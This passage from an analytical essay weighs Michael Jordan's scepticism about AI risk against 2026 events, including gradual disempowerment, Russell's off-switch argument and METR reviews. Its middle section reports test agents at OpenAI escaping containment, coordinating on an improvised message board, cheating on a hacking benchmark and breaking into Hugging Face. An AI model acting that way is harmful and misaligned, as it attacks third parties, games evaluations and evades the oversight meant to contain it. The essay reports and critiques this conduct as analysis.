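1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences.
2. If AI can do these jobs better or more cheaply, institutions that rely on people will lose out to those that don't.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose the means to make them behave.
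4. So humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any machine ever seizing power.

Competition makes the second step plausible. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to hand their management to AI. A firm that does so alone takes customers from its rival. If both do it, neither gains an advantage, and both are worse off because fewer people have wages to spend.

| Decision | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
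|---|---|---|
| Both keep people in charge | $10 million | $10 million |
| Only A hands over to AI | $12 million | $5 million |
| Both hand over to AI | $7 million | $7 million |

A and B each earn more by handing over, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up with $7 million. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing their own choice alone. Jordan told Dawson that people will not tolerate computers telling them what to do and will stay in control for quite a while. The example shows how they might give up control anyway, through a series of individually sensible decisions.

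Jordan would have a good answer, since he said at the Paris conference that regulators should look at the equilibria of a whole system of people and machines, not at its algorithms (Institut Polytechnique de Paris, *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit*, 2025). Here, a $4 million charge on any firm that hands over its management would be enough. A firm that handed over alone would then earn $8 million, less than the $10 million it would earn by keeping people in charge, so both firms would keep people in charge. This is a useful application of mechanism design, and it requires no ban on any algorithm.

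But a government would have to impose the charge, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about governments as well as firms. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, and can police its streets with machines, has less reason to listen to citizens who want the charge. Countries also compete, and one that refuses to charge its firms may attract business from those that do.

The gradual argument depends on machines being able to replace people across most of the economy, not just in some jobs, which someone who shares Jordan's doubts about AGI will question. It also depends on owners and voters failing to act while they still have power, although democracies have sometimes restrained powerful companies. Kulveit and colleagues support the argument by reasoning, and they do not measure anything that has already happened to humanity as a whole.

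Jordan shares more of this worry than his language suggests. He said in May 2026 that he worries more about the relationship between labour and capital than about AI "deciding to take over". He told Dawson he was very concerned that a few people would hold immense power and all the data, and compared them to the American robber barons, whose power took a long time to unwind. He expects that this concentration of power could be unwound too. If it couldn't, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

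### Engineering and the wrong objective

Jordan calls "AI safety" a buzzword, but he has views about how to make AI safe. He doesn't think engineers need to understand a system's inner workings. People can't explain many of their own choices either, he says, and others can still deal with them because they are somewhat predictable. He thinks engineers should study what a system does and build other things around it. If a bank's program refuses someone a loan, a diagram of its circuits won't help, but the bank could show the applicant about 50 similar people, some of whom got loans, so that the applicant can see what to change.

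His main example of a safe system is air travel. Crashes are much rarer than when he was a child, and he credits autopilots that fly most of the time while a human can step in. The host of Machine Learning Street Talk had objected that software acting without direct human supervision brings real risks, and added that flying from one place to another is a well-specified problem. Jordan replied "yes and no", because weather changes and people do stupid things. The heading for this part of the conversation in the show notes, about safety as a property of the whole system, is a fair summary of his position.

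He contrasts this with Silicon Valley. A chemical engineer of the 1940s or 1950s who threw things together to see what worked would have caused many explosions, he says, and hurt many people. The comparison makes chemical engineering look a little safer than it has been. In 1984, long after it had become an established profession, a leak of poisonous gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Engineers learned much of what they know about safety from accidents, and aviation improved in the same way, as investigators studied each crash. Learning from accidents works as long as people survive them and can change the design afterwards.

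Stuart Russell's argument about AI is also an engineering argument. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he objects to the usual way of building AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. He argues that designers will almost always leave something out of the objective, and that the more capable the machine is, the worse the result will be. He compares them to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The machine will also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off.

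Like the war-game machine that Wiener imagined in 1960, such a machine need not resemble a person or feel hostile. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 are a small example. They killed 346 people after an automatic system, acting on false readings from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Jordan could fairly blame failures of the wider system, namely the reliance on a single sensor, the pilots' training and the regulator's weak oversight, while Russell could blame a machine that kept following its instructions against the people trying to correct it. Both would be right, and Boeing had to fix both kinds of fault.

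Russell's remedy should appeal to Jordan, because it depends on uncertainty. He wants machines that do not know for sure what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked out the basic case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a digital assistant is thinking of cancelling its user's meeting. It believes there is an 80% chance that the user would gain 10 units of benefit from this, and a 20% chance that the user would lose 20. Acting at once has an expected value of:

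0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the assistant asks first, and the user blocks the action whenever it would do harm, the expected value is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

So the assistant does better by letting the user stop it. If it were certain that the user would gain 10, it would have no reason to ask. The result also depends on the user's judgement. If the user makes the wrong choice one time in three, asking is worth only 4, the same as acting at once. If the user is wrong more often than that, the assistant would do better to ignore the answer.

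Jordan's complaint that LLMs have no error bars is about uncertainty over facts, while Russell's is about uncertainty over goals. A machine could have excellent error bars on every prediction and still pursue the wrong goal. But both men think overconfidence is dangerous and that designers should build uncertainty in from the start. Jordan comes close to Russell's point when he says a designer should not play God by writing down what humans value. He wants people to express their preferences from the bottom up, in the moment, and he wants the system to respect them.

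They differ most on whether predictable behaviour is enough. The host of Machine Learning Street Talk raised an old philosophical example, a hen who has seen the farmer behave with perfect regularity and has no idea he is about to break her neck. When the host then turned to AlphaFold, Jordan offered prediction-powered inference (PPI) as a remedy for its biases. But PPI would not help with a machine that behaves well only while people can correct it, because every true measurement would come from that period. Some researchers want to look inside the networks partly to check for such behaviour, but Jordan thinks looking inside is often unnecessary.

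### The effect on young people

Jordan is bothered most by the debate's effect on people of 20 or 25. In his view, they are excited about technology and want to build things that help their families. Then famous researchers tell them that the technology will probably wipe out humanity, or that superintelligence will arrive so soon that they will have nothing left to do. He called this "so demoralizing" on Machine Learning Street Talk. He wants them to know that they can do something other than celebrate or panic.

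Messages of the kind he means are easy to find. In August 2025 an Anthropic researcher gave a talk at MIT titled "Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene" (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025). The Anthropocene is the age in which humans dominate the Earth. But the speaker presumably thinks some work is still worth doing, since the talk gives career advice.

There is little evidence about the effect. Jordan has taught since 1988, so his impression of students deserves some weight, but he cites no data. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), by Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, questioned 326 students. About 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war, and half worried that AI would harm their job prospects. More than half also wanted more courses on AI's future effects, which doesn't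 suggest that they had given up. The survey covered one university at one time, and it can't show what made the students worry. Those who feared for their careers may have been listening to Hinton, or may have seen a chatbot do their coursework.

Hoes and Gilardi tested a related claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with 10,800 adults in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. The headlines made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the charge of distraction that Jordan made in 2018. It is weaker evidence about demoralisation, because reading a few headlines is very different from spending years among people who expect the world to end, and the experiments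 did not measure what participants later chose to study.

Besides arguing that the message hurts, Jordan said of the idea of fusing many artificial brains into something incalculably powerful, "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." This can't be right as a general rule. A frightening diagnosis may demoralise a patient, but the doctor still has to find out whether it is correct, because the treatment depends on it. If there is a real chance that advanced AI could kill everyone, young engineers are among the people best placed to prevent it, and keeping the subject from them would also waste their talent.

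His advice makes more sense if the danger is remote or if nothing anyone does now would reduce it. It is also reasonable as advice about tone, since a warning is of little use if it leaves people with nothing to do. Jordan seems to recognise this when he speaks of Bengio, his former postdoctoral researcher, who shares much of Hinton's fear. He told Cerf that Bengio is "a little different" because he takes action and works directly on safety.

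## Autumn 2026: rogue agents, a resignation and calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents (LLMs that can take actions such as running programs) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's computers. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and four days later the heads of the leading laboratories called for slower development. A subject that Jordan considers science fiction had become front-page news. When he met Cerf in a Paris café in late September, he called the summer "totally frustrating".

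### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. To see the most the models could do, it left off some of the safeguards it puts on its public products. It meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to a statement OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July, the agents got online anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

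In August, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they improvised a message board, shared discoveries on it and divided up the work. Over several days they gained control of servers at Hugging Face and of part of OpenAI's own research network, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

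Much of this began with problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and these 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, so the break-in did not improve their scores. They went on because they had read about the test online and believed the grading was stricter than it was.

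OpenAI missed chances to stop it. One team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise what the agents were doing. OpenAI also was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

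Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI then locked away the research model, paused part of the training of its newest models, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It described the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems during tests that a partner had built. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

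### Bad engineering

Cerf asked Jordan whether the Hugging Face incident was "fear marketing" or showed something new about the models. "Both," he replied, "but above all, these are bad engineering practices." He returned to his comparison with chemical engineers, who he said would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. In his view, OpenAI ran "rather stupid experiments" that let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them to. He blamed the science-fiction dreams of Silicon Valley libertarians and the belief that China must be doing the same. He expected alarmists to say the agents were self-aware and looking for a way to destroy humans.

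The companies' own accounts support much of this. OpenAI told its agents to attack software, removed safeguards, did not switch on its monitors and failed to pass on early signs of trouble. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Anthropic's incidents support the point even more clearly, because they began with a faulty set-up.

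But chemical engineers do set off explosions on purpose. They test small quantities in strong, sealed vessels to find out what a substance can do. OpenAI's test had the same aim, but its containment was too weak. Jordan is also wrong that OpenAI let the agents do whatever they wanted. It had barred many of them from the internet and from contact with one another, and they got round both restrictions. One agent wrote that its task did not call for attacking a real outside company, and paused. It resumed after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some agents refused to take part. Unlike chemicals, agents can search for weak points in their containment, so engineers who test them need a margin of safety that allows for escape attempts.

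Blaming bad engineering therefore does not rule out the fear Jordan rejects. Russell's argument about fixed objectives requires a machine that pursues its objective past the limits its designers had in mind, but not one that is self-aware or hostile. Here the objective was a good score on a test. OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training, which had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face but would not have changed what the model had learned to do.

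The incident also complicates Jordan's remedy. In 2021 he told Hanson that he wanted machines to communicate and cooperate, not act autonomously. At OpenAI, cooperation made the agents more dangerous, because agents stuck on separate problems could build on one another's discoveries. Jordan could reply that nobody had designed this group's rules, and that designing such rules is the purpose of the discipline he wants. He would then have to accept that the discipline must also control groups of agents that organise themselves.

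Other experienced sceptics took the incidents seriously without accepting the talk of extinction. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, called the idea that AI systems will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense" in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). But he said that agents were different from chatbots, which he compared to a dog that can bark but not bite. His own worries include cybersecurity and product liability. Liability fits Jordan's economics well, since a company that had to pay for its agents' break-ins would have a reason to build better containment before a test.

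### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X, where his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some of the people building AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

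*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse either of faking it. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone.

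Jordan saw the resignation as part of a pattern, which he called "a grand moralizing performance". He told Cerf that many of the young people at these companies come from the humanities or philosophy, are naive, and have never built products for real people at a large company. He said they know that resigning will attract attention and let them feel virtuous, and that they claim to be giving up money when they "already have their stock options".

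Some of that does not fit Coxon well. Stanciuc describes him as a pretraining researcher, someone who works on the first stage of building an LLM, when it learns from vast amounts of text. That work is technical and central to the product, but it is not the experience of running a reliable service that Jordan values. The remark about stock options is partly right about him. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares there, but still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Earlier researchers who resigned over safety mostly did so after years of work, so Jordan's description may fit them better.

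Coxon's remarks were also more measured than the reaction to them. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would have to if the race continued. He found the word "doom" "kind of silly", and thought that excessive suspicion of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

Even if Jordan were right about every motive, the warning could still be correct. Bayes' rule, which showed how much the spots on the fetal scan should have changed the risk, also applies here. Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks an insider is three times as likely to resign in protest if the danger is real. The resignation then raises the odds to 3 to 19, a chance of about 14%. If insiders would be equally likely to resign whether or not the danger was real, the resignation is no evidence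 and the chance stays at 5%. Discrediting the person who resigned gives the listener no reason to go below 5%, which would take evidence about the machines or the people who control them.

Motives can also lead people to play down a danger. Bengio (2026) wrote in the newsletter Transformer on 8 October that he had long minimised colleagues' arguments because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning. It ended when ChatGPT came out. He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, and urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. In the interview with Cerf, Jordan had just credited Bengio with taking action. That action now included encouraging the kind of resignation that Jordan had dismissed as a performance.

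### Whether researchers share the fear

Cerf asked Jordan whether Coxon's fear reflected a concern he saw every day among young researchers. "Not among researchers," Jordan answered, and went on to talk about the young people in the companies. His answer is wrong as a general statement about the field, though he may have been describing the academics he meets in Paris and Berkeley, whose views he is well placed to report.

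At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another technical team there, also backed Coxon. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and Jordan could fairly ask for the data and error bars behind it. But his reply is hard to explain as marketing, because a company gains little when its own expert says it has no plan for the main danger.

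The concern extends beyond the companies. In October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, signed an open letter calling for an international AI regulator, according to Nichols's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). A letter attracts people who already agree with it, so it cannot show how common a view is, and a survey is better for that. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

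Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and researchers' views may have changed since 2023. Most respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may never mention it at work, which could explain why Jordan does not hear about it. But the respondents were published researchers, and a 5% chance of killing everyone is far higher than any branch of engineering would accept.

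### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers a more careful assessment than Jordan or Coxon. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report claiming that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that this was probably true, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

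The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the evidence independently.

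The verdict supports Jordan's view of the present, since a careful reader of the evidence would not have expected the models of summer 2026 to destroy humanity. It offers less support for his view of the future, because if the models' limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the verdict becomes less reassuring as they improve. Jordan then has to rely on his claims about what machines will be able to do.

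A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), bears on how fast that might happen. Published on 5 November, it drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review concerned AI that speeds up AI research, the recursive self-improvement that Jordan had told Machine Learning Street Talk felt like a metaphor. Crossing the threshold would not mean that progress is running out of control, but evaluators now treat the process as something to measure.

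Jordan and the people he criticises agree that AI systems are being built without adequate engineering methods. He wrote in 2025 that their builders "are winging it". In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September, Bengio said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Hubinger's missing plan and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods support the same conclusion. An engineer who cannot say how likely a structure is to fail cannot say that it is safe. Jordan demands error bars before anyone trusts a model with an important decision, and the same standard counts against confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

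### "It's theater"

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of their most powerful models. He warned that rogue agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by that evening Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed either a slower pace or the essay's direction. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

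ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's plan. Leading companies would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops so they could watch the work almost as employees do. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei also wanted governments to help the companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Rival countries might first ban narrow uses such as making biological weapons, then agree to test models before release. The hardest step would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

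Jordan dismissed the calls to slow down. "It's theater," he told Cerf. He thinks the companies know they will keep going and want to protect themselves by saying they are protecting humanity. He said they ask for regulation but want total control over how it works. He connected this to their plans to list on the stock market. A listed company has to explain its results to shareholders every three months, and one that had missed its targets could say it was busy saving humanity, which he called "a ready-made excuse for avoiding accountability".

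He also doubts that the companies have a sound business. He said that a personal assistant that manages someone's shopping and calendar is useful to some people and annoying to others, and cannot justify such enormous spending. Many firms would prefer to run AI themselves, and can now do so with Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Jordan thinks this could become an "existential threat" to OpenAI and Anthropic.

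David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, also suspects the two companies' motives. He challenged them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the rules it wants. Sacks's test is useful because it relies on the companies' actions, which outsiders can observe, rather than their leaders' private intentions.

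The results so far are mixed. OpenAI's halted training run and postponed listing are costly, and because it has no public shareholders, it has no quarterly call at which to use Jordan's excuse. But staying private also spares it that scrutiny. Amodei said that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. He described the aim as going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", which is consistent with Jordan's claim that the companies mean to keep going.

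The evidence on control is mixed too. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review but did not use it, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic had less control over the November review. It could require METR to remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether this had happened and whether its findings depended on that information. Until a law requires inspections, however, Anthropic decides whether to allow them.

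The safety problem would also become harder if Jordan's forecast about open-weight models came true. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match its own at breaking into computers. If customers left the two American companies for models they ran themselves, the companies' theatre would end, but the dangerous ability would spread to thousands of operators, many with weaker safeguards. Slowing a few laboratories would then achieve little without rules for everyone else.

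### Regulation without the apocalypse

Jordan is suspicious of the companies' proposals, but he does not oppose regulation. On Schrepel's podcast in November, he discussed rules in connection with his work on data markets and the people who supply training data. Citing Wikipedia as one example, he said that AI summaries weaken the incentive to write for it, and he described a market in which value would flow back to contributors.

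The discussion also touched on the European Union's AI Act and the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 theory of regulation held that industries often obtain rules and shape them for their own benefit. His theory is a more rigorous version of Jordan's complaint about theatre, and it helps predict who will gain from a licence that only the largest laboratories can afford. But a hazard can be real even when an industry profits from the safety rules.

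The regulation Jordan prefers, which would pay writers and limit the sale of personal data, would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face in July. His engineering argument is more useful here. The 400 scientists wanted companies to disclose AI breaches. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that the industry should judge its success as airlines do, by how long it has gone without a crash, a comparison Jordan also makes. Aviation investigators publish what they learn from a crash, whereas the OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May did not make clear to the company's security staff what it meant.

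## How his claims about machine ability have fared

If METR's reviewers are right that the risk is low mainly because AI's abilities are limited, it matters how well Jordan has judged those limits. Several of his claims are now old enough to check. He rarely gives dates for his predictions, but he did give one for the big-data winter, and he was wrong.

| When | Claim | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
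| Late 2010s | Within ten years most people will own a household robot | Failed, or about to |
| Late 2010s | Nobody will make machines smarter than people "in our lifetime" | Undecided, but much less safe than it looked |
| 2018 | For the foreseeable future, computers will not match people at reasoning abstractly about real-world situations | Still true of much professional work, by a shrinking margin |
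| 2018 | A system of self-driving cars will look like air-traffic control | Wrong so far |
| 2018 | Engineers do not need an artificial chemist before they can build the factory | True, but weaker as advice |
| 2019 | Somebody will soon announce that they have solved the Turing test | Came true, but was a very safe bet |
| 2021 | AI imitates thought without engaging deeply or creatively | Fair at the time, no longer true in mathematics |
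| 2026 | LLMs have no error bars | Too strong, though the ones they have are unreliable |

Other remarks are too vague to check. According to HEC Paris, he said at the Paris conference in February 2025 that AI "won't break the secret of human intelligence for now". That is a claim about how well scientists understand human intelligence, and a machine could outdo people at everything without revealing how people think.

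### Household robots and the gretch

The two oldest claims come from a public lecture described in Chalkdust's *Mike Jordan on machine learning*. Jordan probably gave the lecture between 2015, when the mathematics magazine began, and 2020, when Ant Financial, a Chinese company he discussed, changed its name. His ten-year forecast would therefore fall due between 2025 and 2030.

Jordan expected the household robot to be "like having a cellphone, but it will move around". Most people still do not own one, even counting robot vacuum cleaners. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid helper, but planned to have staff steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. Here he overestimated machines, so his errors are not all underestimates.

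In the same lecture he used a made-up word to show how far machines were from understanding language. A listener who hears that "the gretch walked from London to Cambridge in an hour" can work out that a gretch has legs and is extremely fast, since the cities are about 50 miles apart. Jordan said that adding the word to a machine-learning algorithm would hardly change its knowledge.

He was right about training, in which one sentence among billions barely changes the weights. But an LLM can use a new word without changing its weights, because it computes its reply from all the text it is given. The sentence about the gretch therefore affects the answer immediately. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words such as "farduddle", and it generally used them sensibly in new sentences.

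Chalkdust concluded that machine learning lacked flexibility. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to flexibility, using small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a 2026 model, says the model scored 99.9%. On the same page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

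### The mathematics of 2026

In his 2018 essay, Jordan credited computers with low-level pattern recognition, which people could in principle do at great cost, but not with high-level reasoning or thought. Pretz (2021), in *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*, paraphrased him as saying that AI systems were "merely imitating human intelligence, not engaging deeply and creatively". The Institute (2021), the engineering magazine that ran her profile of Jordan, also reprinted his forecast about abstract reasoning.

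In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 10,000 points, spaced one unit apart, has 19,800 such pairs, or nearly two for each point. Some other arrangements have more, but Erdős thought the total could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that it can grow faster than that, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

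On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

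Then, on 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

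Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the reasoning. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records all 175,187 modules compiling without an error.

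According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, which began in an easier setting, and says that Claude supplied an important idea near the end. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) describes Claude's contribution as a key chain of steps involving a "theta lift". The proof was a collaboration, but people had been trying to find one for 167 years, so it is hard to describe Claude's part as low-level pattern recognition that people could have done at great cost.

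A defender of Jordan's 2021 view could argue that the result adds less to human understanding than a proof people can follow and teach. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). But Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked October's AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

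Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the November proof to Move 37, the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match that astonished Go players. In 2019 Jordan had cited AlphaGo as a program that does more than recycle human decisions, because it can learn what works from the rules of Go. Lean can play the same role in mathematics as those rules, because it checks whether a proof is valid without relying on human judgement. Jordan's reasoning therefore suggested that machines might overtake people in mathematics, but he does not seem to have drawn that conclusion.

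The proof does not show whether Claude reasons the way a mathematician does. It also does not refute the 2018 forecast, at least as worded, because that forecast was about real-world situations rather than problems about prime numbers.

### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, has run a test closer to Jordan's forecast. It gave models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

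A score of 65% is less useful than it sounds, because if a report has to get 20 things right and a model manages 13, somebody still has to find and fix the other seven. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Jordan's story of the fetal scan involves much the same mistake, where a property of the equipment was taken for a fact about the patient.

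In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, two of them newly released. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt and the staff now partly automate it.

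Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work, so evidence from other trades is useful. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to video, worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects (6) when the test began and 16.1% (about 39) eight months later. It still fell short on about 200.

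These results support Jordan's forecast as a description of the present, but support it less well as a guide to the future, because he never said how long the "foreseeable future" was. He was right if he meant five years from 2018, but if he meant several decades, the speed of the recent gains makes the forecast hard to defend. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. This definition leaves out the physical world and dealings with other people, which are a large part of what Jordan means by real-world situations.

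### The Turing test

In 2019 Jordan suggested that people retire the Turing test before somebody announced a solution. The University of Reading had already announced one in 2014, when it said that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the test by fooling a third of the judges. Few AI researchers took the claim seriously.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much better experiment for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A judge chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen ran this test about 1,000 times with students and online volunteers. They gave some of the models a persona, telling them to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

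| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Without the persona the same model failed, which suggests that the test measures acting as well as intelligence. Judges also relied heavily on small talk, and a longer interview by experts would be harder to pass.

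The announcement came in the title of a careful paper, about six years after Jordan said he expected it "soon". It was hardly the spectacle he feared, because hundreds of millions of people were already talking to chatbots. His 2014 guess that no single moment would mark the arrival of a new intelligence was closer to what happened. Neither forecast required him to judge what machines could do, since anyone can announce a solution, and a gradual arrival is compatible with almost any final level of ability.

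### Do language models have error bars?

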